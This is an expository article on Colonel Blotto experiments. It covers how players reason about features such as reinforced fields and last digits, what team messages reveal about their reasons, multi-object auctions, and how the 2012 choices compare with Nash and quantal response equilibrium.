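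Both groups left the edge fields empty more often than the middle ones. Students left field 6 empty 22% of the time and field 1 19% of the time, compared with 11% for each of the two middle fields. Readers left the edge fields empty 20% and 19% of the time, and the middle fields 8% and 9%. The amount 30 was most common in fields 3 and 4. The students saw the fields in a column and the readers saw them in a row, so the layout can't fully explain the pattern. Field 6 was neglected slightly more than field 1, perhaps because people fill in the fields in order, assign too much to the early ones, and give the last one whatever remains.

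Although players chose thousands of different allocations, a few were very popular. Ignoring order, these eight account for between 41% and 45% of all choices:

| Allocation, in any order | Students | Score | Readers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-20-20-20-20-20 | 11.4% | 2.33 | 11.1% | 2.09 |
| 30-30-30-30-0-0 | 11.2% | 2.92 | 13.3% | 2.90 |
| 120-0-0-0-0-0 | 4.7% | 0.99 | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| 40-40-40-0-0-0 | 4.1% | 2.78 | 4.5% | 2.81 |
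| 30-30-20-20-10-10 | 2.9% | 2.74 | 2.0% | 2.66 |
| 24-24-24-24-24-0 | 2.8% | 3.12 | 4.0% | 2.94 |
| 30-30-29-29-1-1 | 2.2% | 3.27 | 2.5% | 3.18 |
| 21-21-21-21-21-15 | 2.0% | 3.20 | 4.8% | 2.81 |

The order in which people arranged their numbers was also far from random. Four 30s can be placed on six fields in 15 ways, but about four-fifths of the people who used four 30s left the last two fields empty, the first two, or the first and last.

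The most successful of the eight, 30-30-29-29-1-1, is the only one that puts one troop on each weak field. Putting all 120 troops on one field guarantees a poor score, and Arad and Rubinstein suspect that some of the players who did this were not paying attention.

### The allocation that won both tournaments

Two people, one in each group, won with the same allocation, 2-31-31-31-23-2. It won an average of 3.83 fields per match against the students and 3.77 against the readers.

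The winner among the readers explained that they had decided to give up two fields, but to make opponents use some troops to win them. The player reasoned that others would probably leave some fields empty, so one troop might be enough to win there, and two would also beat anyone who had used one. Putting two troops in each of these fields left 116 for the other four, or 29 each. By raising three of the four to 31, the player could beat people who had split their remaining troops evenly and also people who had used 30s. The player put the weak fields at the edges because that seemed logical.

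All three features appear in this explanation, and the player considered them more or less one at a time. The reasoning about the weak fields goes from 0 to 1 to 2, as the theory describes. The choice of four strong fields follows the theory much less closely, because the player simply decided to give up two fields and mentioned neither the equal split nor opponents who might reinforce five.

The winning allocation does well because it beats what was popular. It wins four or five of the six fields against eight of the nine allocations that each attracted at least 1% of participants overall, counting different orders of the same numbers separately, but only three against the ninth, 40-40-40-0-0-0.

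Luck played a smaller part in winning than one might think. Arad and Rubinstein searched for allocations that would have done better than the winning ones. They found none against the students and only a slightly better one, 3-2-31-31-31-22, against the readers. All 30 leading allocations in the two tournaments put one, two or three troops on exactly two fields. In the 11 classes with at least 60 players, ten of the 11 winners reinforced four fields. The other won with 7-33-33-7-33-7, which has the same amounts as the best response to the full set of four-field allocations.

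Arad and Rubinstein also estimated how much each feature contributed to the score. Players who reinforced four fields scored about half a field more per match than those who reinforced three or fewer (0.52 among the students and 0.47 among the readers). Players who used a 1 or a 2 as the last digit on at least three fields scored nearly 0.4 more. Those who put fewer troops on both edges than on any other field scored 0.19 more among the students and 0.14 more among the readers. Together these features account for 36% of the variation in the students' scores and 44% in the readers'. Players who took twice as long to decide scored about 0.1 of a field more on average.

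None of this shows that the successful players reasoned in steps, because an allocation like 2-31-31-31-23-2 scores well against this population no matter how a player chose it.

### Did the same people reason in steps in another game?

In the 91–100 game, requests for 97, 98 and 99 shekels correspond to one to three steps of reasoning. The share of readers who made such a request varied with the number of fields they reinforced in Blotto:

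| Reinforced fields | Readers who asked for 97–99 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 1 | 42% |

Players who reinforced four or five fields were more likely to have reasoned in steps in the other game. Arad and Rubinstein report that 42% of players who reinforced two fields or fewer had done so, but their breakdown shows that this figure applies only to those who reinforced one or two fields, and that the share was lower among players who split equally. Because the share was 50% among players who reinforced three fields, they think some of these players were continuing the chain by intuition, even if it wasn't a good idea.

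The pattern is the same for last digits. Of the readers who used a 1 or a 2 as a last digit at least once, 57% had asked for 97 to 99 shekels, compared with 45% of the rest. The gap is widest when the two features are combined. The figure is 59% among readers who reinforced four or five fields and also used a 1 or a 2, compared with 39% among those who reinforced fewer than three fields and used neither digit.

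A quarter of the readers showed signs of reasoning in steps about both features. If the two were unrelated, the share would have been about 18%, so people who thought further about one feature tended to think further about the other.

This is the experiment's best evidence for the step-by-step interpretation, because the 91–100 game is much easier to interpret than Blotto. But the evidence is modest, since 49% of all readers asked for 97 to 99, only six percentage points less than among those who reinforced four fields. More careful or more numerate people might do better in both games without using the same kind of reasoning. Readers in the top fifth of the Blotto tournament had also asked for 97 to 99 more often than the others (60% compared with 46%).

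The comparison cannot confirm the number of steps either. Arad and Rubinstein put 97, 98 and 99 into one category because, in their experience, a person's level in one game does little to predict their level in a different kind of game. The readers had also just played two games that encourage reasoning in steps, which Arad and Rubinstein mention as a possible reason why the readers reinforced four or five fields more often than the students did. The students had not played the other games, so the same comparison cannot be made for them.

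### Two results that would count against the theory

Arad and Rubinstein named two results that would refute their theory. One is a distribution of allocations roughly consistent with Nash equilibrium, which clearly didn't occur. In equilibrium, all the allocations in use would earn the same average score, but here the averages ran from about 1 to 3.83. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski later proved that allocations using only one or two fields never appear in an equilibrium of the two-player game, yet nearly one student in twenty put everything on a single field. But this was an easy test to pass, since first-time players could miss equilibrium for many reasons unrelated to features.

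The other result would be a distribution of steps within a feature that differs significantly from the levels found in other games, particularly if almost everybody chose the same value. No value came close to attracting everybody. The comparison with other games is less comfortable:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91–100 game, readers | 14% | 18% | 21% | 10% |
| Reinforced fields, readers | 11% | 14% | 33% | 22% |
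| Reinforced fields, students | 12% | 8% | 26% | 22% |

Among the students, step 2 was more than three times as common as step 1, while in the 91–100 game the two were almost equal. The students' choices fit the Poisson distribution of the cognitive hierarchy model poorly. If the average number of steps is τ, level 1 should be τ times as common as level 0, and level 2 should be τ/2 times as common as level 1. For the students, the first ratio gives a τ of 0.7 and the second gives 6.5. For the readers' requests in the 91–100 game, the two values are 1.3 and 2.3, which are of the same order of magnitude.

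Arad and Rubinstein set no threshold for how different the distributions would have to be, so it is hard to say whether the theory fails the test. The theory can be partly defended because a player who sticks to multiples of ten cannot reinforce five fields, but can easily reinforce four with 30-30-30-30-0-0. Without the people who chose that allocation, step 2 falls to about 15% of the students and 20% of the readers. It is then roughly twice as common as step 1 among the students and 1.4 times as common among the readers, which is not far from the result in the 91–100 game. There are also more than a hundred times as many four-field allocations as five-field ones, so somebody who concentrates troops intuitively is much more likely to reinforce four fields than five.

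But if this defence is right and people chose 30-30-30-30-0-0 because the numbers are round, they didn't necessarily expect others to reinforce five fields. They may also have wanted to win a majority of the six. Arad and Penczynski (2024) found in *Multi-Dimensional Reasoning in Competitive Resource Allocation Games* that some players do aim to win a certain number of fields.

The tournament with nine states and majority scoring supports the same conclusion. Dagaev and colleagues again counted each additional state given up as another step. By this rule, 54.6% of the human entrants in the first tournament had taken four steps and only 18% had taken one, two or three. This is difficult to believe, because people rarely reach a fourth step in simpler games. The entrants counted as taking four steps had five strong states, the smallest number that wins a match, and a person can see that without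 any chain of reasoning about opponents. Dagaev and colleagues caution that they inferred the levels from the allocations and that people could have reached the same allocation in different ways.

### Players outside the chain and the choice of features

Another 31% of the students and 20% of the readers reinforced only one or two fields. A minority of them put all their troops on one field. No number of steps leads from the equal split to reinforcing so few fields, and Arad and Rubinstein say only that doing so seems to involve less deliberation. They also limit their claim to a significant group of players. Players at steps 0 to 2 make up 46% of the students and 58% of the readers, including the equal splitters, who may not have reasoned about opponents at all.

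Part of the 31% comes from the definition of a reinforced field. Players who chose 30-30-20-20-10-10 count as reinforcing two fields, although they kept a reasonable number of troops on at least four. In the later paper *Multidimensional Reasoning in Games*, Arad and Rubinstein (2019) count a field as reinforced if it receives at least its equal share. By that definition, 30-30-20-20-10-10 reinforces four fields and the equal split reinforces all six. The chain would then run 6, 5, 4, which looks more natural than 0, 5, 4, but the shares in the table would change and the conclusions might too.

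The 2019 paper also formally defines the proper response. The player treats all strategies with a given combination of features as equally likely, considers changing one feature at a time, and looks for the strategy that does best. A combination is stable if the player has no reason to change any single feature. Arad and Rubinstein apply this to a three-field Blotto game in which a tie is worth half a point. Their features are the number of reinforced fields and whether the amounts rise steadily, fall steadily or do neither. The only stable combination is two reinforced fields with amounts that neither rise nor fall steadily.

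With six troops, nine allocations have this combination. The allocation 3-0-3 beats four of them and draws with the other five, for an average of 1.72 points, while no allocation outside the combination averages more than 1.56. Reinforcing two of three fields resembles reinforcing four of six, which did best in the 2012 tournaments. But this kind of stability is meant to describe experienced players, and Arad and Rubinstein acknowledge that a single-play experiment doesn't test it.

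A different list of features can produce a different stable combination. Arad and Rubinstein consider this an advantage, because the way people see a game affects how they play it. They compare choosing the features to choosing the players and payoffs in any other model, which also takes judgment. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because the rules of an experiment fix the players and payoffs but don't determine whether people care about features such as last digits.

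This freedom is more of a concern because the results of the Blotto experiment led to the new concept, as Arad (2010) wrote in a seminar abstract. If the choice of features came from these allocations, the same allocations can't provide an independent test of it. The response times and the 91–100 game help because they are separate evidence, but neither shows what a player was thinking about. Arad and Penczynski accept that the 2012 choices could not distinguish people who reasoned about features from people who reasoned about whole allocations, so they had new players explain their choices in writing to a teammate.

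## What players say when they explain their allocations

Two players can reach the same allocation by different reasoning. Suppose one expects most opponents to choose 30-30-30-30-0-0, looks for an allocation that beats it, and finds 31-31-31-25-1-1, which wins five fields. The other follows Arad and Rubinstein's procedure. Without ever imagining a complete allocation, this player decides to have four strong fields, to use mostly 1s as last digits because other people like round numbers, and to put the weak fields at the end. Both end up with the same six numbers, so a researcher who sees only the allocation can't tell which reasoning produced it.

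Even an equal split, which looks like the choice of someone who hasn't thought much, can have an argument behind it. One student who proposed it argued that equal amounts gave the best chance because no field mattered more than another. Arad and Penczynski quote this student in an early draft of their paper and remark that the argument would be hard to guess from the allocation.

The number of steps a player takes is also hard to infer from choices. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* reports an experiment in which 72 students played both the beauty contest and a rearranged version of the 11–20 game. The correlation between their choices in the two games was −0.02. When coders inferred each student's level from a written argument, the correlation was about 0.26 or 0.27, depending on how generously they interpreted the arguments.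 Neither of these is significant at the 5% level, but people may be somewhat more consistent across games than their choices suggest.

### Arguments between teammates

Players who are just asked to explain their choices have little reason to answer carefully. In *Out of your mind*, Burchardi and Penczynski (2014) gave players a reason. Two strangers form a team and share whatever it earns. Each proposes a choice and writes a message arguing for it. The two messages arrive at the same time, so each argument is the writer's own. Each teammate then makes a final choice, and the computer picks one of the two at random to count for the team. A message is the only way to influence a teammate, so a clear argument can earn money.

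The method gives fairly repeatable results. In the beauty contest with a fraction of two-thirds, the average starting belief of players who reasoned about others did not differ significantly between the original experiment (55.3) and the 2026 replication (57.6). Individual starting points were more scattered in the replication, where 37% of these players named exactly 50, compared with 58% in the original.

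Arad and Penczynski adapted the method for 249 students at two Israeli universities. All played two Blotto tournaments with the same scoring as in 2012, one with 120 troops and six fields and the other with 210 troops and seven fields. About half also played two first-price auctions, and the rest played two all-pay auctions. Students had a new teammate in each game and wrote all four proposals before they saw any messages, so no one could pick up ideas from a teammate. The winning team in each Blotto tournament shared 30 shekels.

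Students explained their reasoning in 85% of decisions. In the rest, they left the message blank or wrote something like "Trust me, I know what I am doing." This left 211 usable messages for the six-field game and 212 for the seven-field game.

### Whether persuading a teammate changes the choice

Someone who has to convince a stranger might think harder than someone playing alone, or might prefer an allocation that is easy to defend. Arad, Grubiak and Penczynski (2022), in *Does communicating within a team influence individuals' reasoning and decisions?*, tested this online with 750 students from two British universities. They assigned the students at random to four groups:

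- students who played alone
- students who had a teammate but no contact with them
- students who exchanged proposals with a teammate
- students who exchanged proposals and written arguments

One of the three tasks was the 120-troop Blotto game. Every group faced the allocations of the students who played alone, so differences in opponents could not explain differences in play.

Before any exchange, the four groups made similar Blotto choices, with no significant differences in expected score or in the share who reinforced three to five fields. The only significant difference across the three tasks was in an auction, where students who sent only a proposal bid lower than those who played alone (p = 0.046). Students who also wrote an argument did not bid lower, and Arad and colleagues treat the result as an outlier. With so many comparisons, one such result is not surprising.

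After the exchange, students often moved towards a teammate's proposal when it was the more sophisticated of the two, especially if it came with a written argument. In the six-field game of Arad and Penczynski, the share of students who used only multiples of ten fell from 43% in the proposals to 33% in the final choices, and the share who reinforced two fields or fewer fell from 37% to 28%. Because teammates influenced the final choices, the proposals are the better guide to how individuals think.

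This is good evidence that writing to a teammate does not change what people choose, but weaker evidence that their written reasons led to the choice. A student could choose four strong fields by instinct and then look for an argument that sounds convincing, and the allocation would be the same as if the student had played alone.

### Coding the messages

For each type of game, two research assistants independently noted which features a student discussed and what kind of reason the student gave for each. They worked from a list that Arad and Penczynski had drawn up after a pilot study, and they could add to it. At first they agreed on 84% of the features but only 61% of the reasons. After discussing their differences, they agreed on all of the features and all but 35 of the 1,655 reasons. The results about reasons are therefore less certain than those about features.

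Assistants who start with a list of features may read features into messages that don't mention them. Arad and Penczynski therefore asked another assistant, who did not know the theory, to sort the messages into her own categories. She created ten for the six-field game, including focusing on some of the fields, favouring the middle ones and avoiding round numbers. Her categories correspond closely to the original list. The two codings were identical for 84% of the messages in this game, 77% in the three-object all-pay auction and 57% in the three-object first-price auction.

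A machine-learning classification adds less evidence, because the program was trained on the assistants' codes and would have reproduced any bias they shared. It was also poor at detecting the most common feature, the number of reinforced fields. It found this feature in 98% of the Blotto messages, whereas the assistants found it in 85%. It agreed with them 87% of the time, only slightly more than the 85% it would have reached by marking the feature as present in every message.

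Newer language models are better at classifying messages. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, gave four models the instructions earlier researchers had written for human coders. The models agreed with the human coders on 82% to 88% of messages in three data sets, two of which concern level-k reasoning. None of the data come from Blotto, and the comparison includes only messages on which two human coders had agreed, which are probably clearer than the rest.

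### The features that players discussed

The assistants found these features in the Blotto messages:

| Feature | Six fields | Seven fields |
|---|---|---|
| How many fields to reinforce | 86% | 87% |
| Which fields to reinforce | 39% | 38% |
| Last digits on weak fields | 22% | 26% |
| Last digits on reinforced fields | 21% | 18% |
| Unequal amounts on reinforced fields | 7% | 8% |

About 60% of the messages discuss at least two features. Fewer than 10% discuss none, and these include arguments about whole allocations. For example, one student proposed 19-21-18-22-17-23, arguing that everyone would choose either the equal split or this pattern.

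A student who proposed 0-38-41-41-0-0 was more typical. This student gave different kinds of reasons for two features of the allocation, choosing three strong fields to have a chance of winning half of the six, and 41 because anyone else with the same plan would probably use 40.

Even if none of the students who sent no usable message thought about features, 78% of all students in the six-field game and 80% in the seven-field game did. But these figures include students who mentioned only one feature, usually the number of fields to reinforce. The theory is about separate decisions on several features, and on the same assumption only 51% to 53% of students described more than one.

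Also, someone who had thought of 30-30-30-30-0-0 as a whole would still find it hard to defend the allocation to a teammate without mentioning that four fields are strong. Students' comments about their opponents are more informative. In the six-field game, 52% stated a belief about some feature of other people's allocations, while only 3% stated a belief about complete allocations. Arad and Penczynski point out that a complete allocation might be even easier to put into words than a feature.

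### Reasons without beliefs about opponents

The messages support the idea that people think about features. They give much less support to the idea that people choose each feature by working through steps of reasoning about their opponents. These are the reasons students gave in the two Blotto games combined:

| Feature | Instinct or chance | One step | Two steps | Reason without a stated belief | No reason |
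|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many fields to reinforce | 2% | 27% | 1% | 64% | 6% |
| Last digits on weak fields | 2% | 57% | 5% | 22% | 15% |
| Last digits on reinforced fields | 1% | 78% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Which fields to reinforce | 20% | 44% | 0% | 3% | 33% |

Arad and Rubinstein interpret reinforcing four of six fields as two steps of reasoning. Here 27% of students proposed four strong fields in the six-field game, but only 1% of the reasons they gave for how many fields to reinforce involved two steps. Nearly two-thirds of the reasons referred to no belief about opponents. One student wrote that it was better to be certain of winning half the fields than to gamble on all of them. Others wanted to win a majority because they could not win every field and thought that less than half would not be enough.

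The rules give no bonus for winning half or most of the fields in a match, and no allocation guarantees winning half. For example, a player who puts 40 troops on each of three fields wins none of them against an opponent who does the same.

In the seven-field game, a player who starts from the equal split and gives up one more field at each step would reinforce six fields, then five, then four. Reaching four would take three steps, one more than in the six-field game. Yet four was the most common number of reinforced fields, at 31% of proposals, compared with 20% for five and 6% for six. Four is the smallest majority in both games, so players who simply want to win most of the fields would choose it in either.

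Arad and Penczynski acknowledge that many of these reasons could rest on unstated beliefs. But students could state beliefs in the message format, as their reasons for choosing last digits show. Most of those reasons were one-step responses to a simple guess about opponents, such as putting one troop on a field in case the other team had left it empty. However, only about one student in five discussed the last digits on reinforced fields, and these may have been the more careful players.

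Students gave almost no belief-free reasons for choosing which fields to reinforce. This makes sense because all the fields are worth the same, so only opponents' choices can make one field better than another. Students who did not think about opponents mostly gave no reason or chose by taste, like the one who picked fields 1, 3, 5 and 7 because they "look nice and symmetric." Those who did think about opponents made conflicting guesses. Some put their troops in the middle because they expected others to favour the edges, and some did the opposite. This lack of a shared starting point fits Arad and Rubinstein's decision not to include steps of reasoning for the choice of fields.

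Players also give reasons that don't involve beliefs about their opponent in a game designed for level-k reasoning. In the rearranged 11–20 game, the amounts are in a row of boxes, with 19 at the far left and 20 at the far right. A player earns a bonus by choosing the box just to the left of the opponent's. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* reports that 47 of the 72 students proposed 19 or 20, and that 34 of those 47 mentioned wanting a safe payoff. Someone who looked only at choices could have mistaken the students who proposed 19 for the deepest reasoners, because a player who starts from 20 would need nine steps to reach 19.

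### Auctions for several objects

The auctions show whether people consider similar features when the setting and payoffs change. In the simpler first-price auction, three teams bid for three objects worth 100 points each. A team's bids could total at most 120 points, and it paid only for the objects it won. In the simpler all-pay auction, each team had 60 points to bid on three objects worth 90 each. It paid every bid, win or lose, and kept any points it did not bid. Each auction also had a four-object version in which one object was worth a different amount from the others.

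Students again discussed how many objects to compete for, which ones, and what kind of bids to make. At least 78% of students in every auction thought about such features, even counting those without a usable message as not having done so. In the all-pay auctions, students also discussed how many points to hold back in more than a quarter of the messages. Holding back points has no value in Blotto.

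The reasons differed more than the features did. Among the reasons for how many objects to compete for, 48% in the first-price auctions were one-step responses to opponents, compared with 12% in the all-pay auctions. Among the reasons for the size of high bids in the first-price auctions, 62% included no stated belief, and these were often about profit. One student suggested bidding 60 for an object worth 110 because winning it would leave 50 points. There was also a clear two-step argument in the first-price auctions, where a student bid 78 on the most valuable object because everyone else would expect too much competition for it and avoid it.

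Students who mentioned more features in one game tended to mention more in another, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.58. This may be partly because some students write longer messages than others. A stricter test is whether the same student mentions the same feature in two games. The average correlation was 0.42 between the two Blotto games but only 0.11 between Blotto and the auctions. Arad and Penczynski consider 0.11 reasonably high, because Rubinstein found an average of 0.04 between people's choices in different games. Even so, knowing which features a student considered in Blotto is little help in predicting which ones they will consider in an auction. The main exception was what to put on weak fields or objects, which had a correlation of 0.30 between Blotto and the all-pay auctions.

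### Features and scores

Arad and Penczynski also calculated how each proposal would score on average against the proposals of the other students who played that game. The last row shows what an equal split would have scored:

| Features mentioned | Blotto, six fields | Blotto, seven fields | First-price, three objects | First-price, four objects | All-pay, three objects | All-pay, four objects |
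|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 3.12 | 42.0 | 66.3 | 94.9 | 108.4 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 3.23 | 44.5 | 62.6 | 100.3 | 128.9 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 3.33 | 42.0 | 63.4 | 100.0 | 133.1 |
| 4 | 3.28 | 3.41 | 40.4 | 62.3 | 108.9 | 152.1 |
| Equal split | 2.67 | 2.96 | 39.3 | 63.8 | 106.0 | 148.4 |

Students who mentioned more features generally scored higher in Blotto and the all-pay auctions, but not in the first-price auctions. The figures for students who mentioned four features are the least reliable, since there were only 5 to 14 such students per game.

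Students who considered a feature did not necessarily choose well. In the six-field game, those who mentioned only one feature did worse on average than an equal split would have. In the all-pay auctions, those who mentioned two or three also did worse on average than an equal split. Some of these students had thought about holding points back, which tended to go with lower scores.

The features also differed in how closely they were related to success. Among Blotto players who mentioned at least one feature, those who discussed the last digits on weak fields scored about 0.38 of a field more than the others in both games. Those who discussed how many fields to reinforce did not score higher than the others, and in the seven-field game they scored 0.34 of a field lower. Nearly everyone discussed this feature, so success depended on the number they chose.

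The best proposal in the six-field game was 2-3-41-41-31-2, which won 3.61 fields on average and closely resembles the winning allocation from 2012. The player who proposed it may have done well because they considered several features, but Arad and Penczynski note that people who are good at such games probably both choose better allocations and have more to say about them.

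## What Nash equilibrium predicts for a single play

When Arad and Rubinstein published their Blotto results in 2012, they knew of no equilibrium analysis of their version of the game, in which ties count as losses. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski later found an equilibrium that a player could follow using 41 numbered slips of paper, without guessing what opponents would do.

### An equilibrium of the 120-troop game

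The player groups the six fields into three pairs and assigns 40 troops to each pair. They then draw a whole number from 0 to 40, put that many troops on the first field of every pair, and the rest on the second. A draw of 0 gives 0-40-0-40-0-40, a draw of 13 gives 13-27-13-27-13-27, and a draw of 20 gives the equal split. On any one field, each amount from 0 to 40 has probability 1/41.

As in the earlier game with six troops, an opponent's troops are worth the same on every field. Each of the first 41 troops on a field adds 1/41 to the chance of winning it, and any beyond that are wasted. An opponent who puts no more than 41 of the 120 troops on any field therefore wins 120/41 fields on average, or about 2.93. If both players use the strategy, each earns 120/41 and neither can gain by changing.

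A match between two such players who pair the fields in the same way shows where this number comes from. If they draw different numbers, the player with the higher number wins the first field of every pair and loses the second, so each player wins three fields. When they draw the same number, which happens one time in 41, all six fields tie and neither player scores. Each player's average score is therefore 3 × 40/41 = 120/41.

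The equilibrium still holds when ties count as losses. Every amount from 0 to 40 has the same 1/41 chance of a tie, so choosing a different amount in this range doesn't make a tie less likely. Putting 41 troops on a field instead of 40 rules out a tie there and raises the chance of winning by 1/41, but the extra troop has to come from another field, where the chance of winning falls by the same amount.

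The opponent also gains nothing from knowing that all three pairs have the same split, because the score is the number of fields won. Under majority scoring, where only winning the match counts, this knowledge would help. The allocation 27-41-26-0-26-0 beats the pairing strategy by four fields to two whenever the number drawn is 25 or less, which has probability 26/41. Otherwise it usually wins only one field, so it still averages 120/41 fields even though it wins most of its matches. The pairing strategy therefore doesn't show what equilibrium looks like in tournaments with majority scoring, such as the one run by Dagaev and colleagues.

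### Earlier results and other budgets

The uniform distribution on each field comes from Hart (2008). *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games* gives optimal strategies for all Blotto games with indivisible troops and equal budgets, under the usual rule for ties. Hart first solved an easier game, the General Lotto game, in which a player's budget has to hold only on average. For 120 troops and six fields, each player in this game chooses any probability distribution over troop numbers with an average of 20, and drawing each whole number from 0 to 40 with equal probability is optimal. A Blotto strategy must produce these same frequencies on every field using allocations of exactly 120 troops, and the pairs do this.

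With an odd number of fields, a player can't pair them all, but suitable strategies still exist if the troops divide equally among the fields, as in the earlier example with six troops and three fields.

*Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) reviews known results for other versions of the game. The version in which players can divide troops into fractions is almost completely solved. Borel and Ville solved the case of equal budgets and three fields in 1938, Gross and Wagner extended it to any number of fields in 1950, and Roberson completed the cases with unequal budgets in 2006. Roberson also derived the marginal distributions, which for equal budgets are uniform from zero to twice the equal share, as in the game with whole troops.

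Unequal budgets are harder to analyze when troops are indivisible. Suppose one colonel has 120 troops for six fields and the other has fewer, with the usual rule for ties. If the weaker colonel has fewer than 20 troops, the stronger one wins every field by putting 20 on each. Dziubiński's results cover a weaker colonel with exactly 20 troops or with 38 or more, but there is still no general formula for 21 to 37. For particular games, computer scientists have found algorithms fast enough to calculate an equilibrium in practice.

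### How many allocations can appear in an equilibrium

The pairing strategy uses only 41 of the game's 234,531,275 allocations, and 30-30-30-30-0-0 is not one of them. But Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski prove that every allocation with at most 40 troops on each field has a positive probability in some equilibrium, so a player who chooses 30-30-30-30-0-0 in a single play is still consistent with equilibrium.

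Their proof starts with a version of the pairing strategy in which the player draws a separate number for each pair. This gives 41³ = 68,921 equally likely allocations, and each amount from 0 to 40 is still equally likely on every field. The allocation 30-30-30-30-0-0 is not among them, because its first two fields add up to 60. But these two are:

- 30-10-30-10-0-40
- 10-30-10-30-40-0

Swapping the two allocations' amounts on the second, fourth and sixth fields gives 30-30-30-30-0-0 and 10-10-10-10-40-40, which both use exactly 120 troops. If the player uses these instead, each field still receives the same amounts with the same probabilities. An opponent's expected score depends only on these probabilities, so the new strategy is also part of an equilibrium. The same swap works for any allocation that stays within the limit of 40.

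There are 63,738,149 allocations that put at most 40 troops on every field, or 27% of the total. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski can rule out only the 1,791 allocations that put troops on just one or two fields. These win at most two fields, while the pairing strategy wins at least 120/41 (about 2.93) on average against any opponent. The remaining 171 million or so allocations use at least three fields and put more than 40 troops on at least one, as 60-30-30-0-0-0 does. Nobody knows whether these can appear in an equilibrium. Under the usual rule for ties they cannot, so the limit of 40 is exact in that version.

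Game theorists often narrow a large set of equilibria by eliminating weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. No allocation in this game weakly dominates another. For example, 24-24-24-24-24-0 does not dominate the equal split, because it scores zero against itself, since all six fields tie, whereas the equal split wins the last field against it. The same argument applies to any two different allocations, because each must have more troops than the other on at least one field.

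This depends on the rule for ties. If a tie is worth half a point, 115-1-1-1-1-1 weakly dominates 120-0-0-0-0-0. The argument also covers only comparisons between single allocations. The pairing strategy, a mixture of allocations, does better than 120-0-0-0-0-0 against every opponent. This comparison eliminates the allocations with troops on only one or two fields, but those are the ones equilibrium already excludes.

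Equilibria can also differ in how much the players earn. Suppose one player uses the pairing strategy but draws only even numbers, and the other draws only odd ones. They never tie, so each wins three fields instead of 2.93, and neither can gain by changing strategy. In the usual version of the game, all equilibria give a player the same payoff, but this can fail when the two players value the fields differently, as *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (2015) shows.

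In the equilibrium with odd and even numbers, players would have to coordinate on who uses odd numbers and who uses even ones. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski give another reason to focus on uniform marginal distributions. Only strategies with these distributions remain in equilibrium both when a tie is worth slightly more than half a point and when it is worth slightly less.

### Testing equilibrium on the 2012 choices

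A single choice can seldom rule out equilibrium play. Of the eight most popular unordered allocations in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, only 120-0-0-0-0-0 is impossible in equilibrium. The equal split (20-20-20-20-20-20), 30-30-30-30-0-0 and the winning 2-31-31-31-23-2 are possible.

Thousands of choices together are much more informative. If the players as a population were following an equilibrium with uniform marginal distributions, the data should look like the second column of this table:

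| | Equilibrium | Students | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts ending in 0 | 12% | 62% | 56% |
| Amounts ending in 6 or 7 | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Share choosing the equal split | at most 2.4% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| Average number of reinforced fields | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Score of the equal split | 2.93 | 2.33 | 2.09 |
| Score of the winning allocation | 2.93 | 3.83 | 3.77 |

Five of the 41 amounts from 0 to 40 end in 0, which is 12%. The observed shares are four to five times as large, and with thousands of players this can't be chance.

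The marginal distributions also limit how many players can choose the equal split. In any equilibrium with uniform marginal distributions, only one player in 41 puts exactly 20 troops on the first field, so at most one in 41 can choose the equal split. This includes any equilibrium that a researcher might construct afterwards to match popular choices.

The scores can test the equilibrium prediction without assuming uniform distributions. In equilibrium, all the scores should be equal, since otherwise some players could gain by switching allocations. Against thousands of opponents, luck would change an allocation's average score by only a few hundredths of a field, but the winner among the students scored 1.5 fields more than the equal split.

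Although the full set of equilibria is unknown, the common score must fall within a narrow range. A player can secure at least 120/41 (about 2.93) fields with the pairing strategy, and two players who follow the same strategy cannot average more than three each. So if everyone in a population follows the same equilibrium strategy, every allocation in use earns between 2.93 and 3 fields. The actual average in both groups was about 2.7.

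An undiscovered equilibrium of this kind could not explain the round numbers either. Each tie reduces the two players' combined score by one point, so if both earn at least 120/41, matches can average at most 6/41 tied fields. In both groups, more than 55% of all amounts end in 0. Any share of 55% or more would produce more ties than that limit allows, even if players spread those amounts evenly over the 13 multiples of ten from 0 to 120 and spread the remaining amounts evenly too.

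The readers provide the cleaner test because they actually competed in one large tournament, while the students played in classes averaging 36 players.

Equilibrium predicts coarser measures much better. Its average number of reinforced fields is nearly right for the readers and not far off for the students. The typical amounts are also close to its predictions. Uniform distributions imply that a third of the amounts on each field are at most about 13, half are at most 20 and two-thirds are at most about 27. Among the students, the median was 20 or 21 on every field, and the point below which two-thirds of amounts fell was between 21 and 28. A researcher who looked only at such measures might conclude that people play equilibrium. People depart from it mainly by favoring round numbers and particular allocations, which opponents could exploit.

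The equilibrium strategy would have done reasonably well in this tournament. It wins at least 2.93 fields on average against any opponent, and more against those who put over 40 troops on a field. Against 120-0-0-0-0-0, it wins an average of 4.88. Because 4.7% of students chose some ordering of that allocation, the equilibrium strategy would have averaged at least 3.02 fields in the tournament, well above a typical student's score. But it would have scored far less than the winner, who took advantage of how the others played.

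### Allowing for errors

Nash equilibrium assumes that players never make mistakes. *Quantal response equilibrium*, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, drops this assumption but still requires correct beliefs. Players choose better strategies more often than worse ones, and they correctly anticipate how often others make errors. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe this as replacing sharp best responses with smoothed ones.

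In the most common version, called logit, the probability of strategy s is

p(s) = e^(λu(s)) / Σₜ e^(λu(t)),

where the sum covers all strategies t, and u(s) is the average payoff of s against opponents who also choose according to p. This resembles the formula for quantal level-k, except that players there respond to what they believe about lower levels, which may be wrong. As λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

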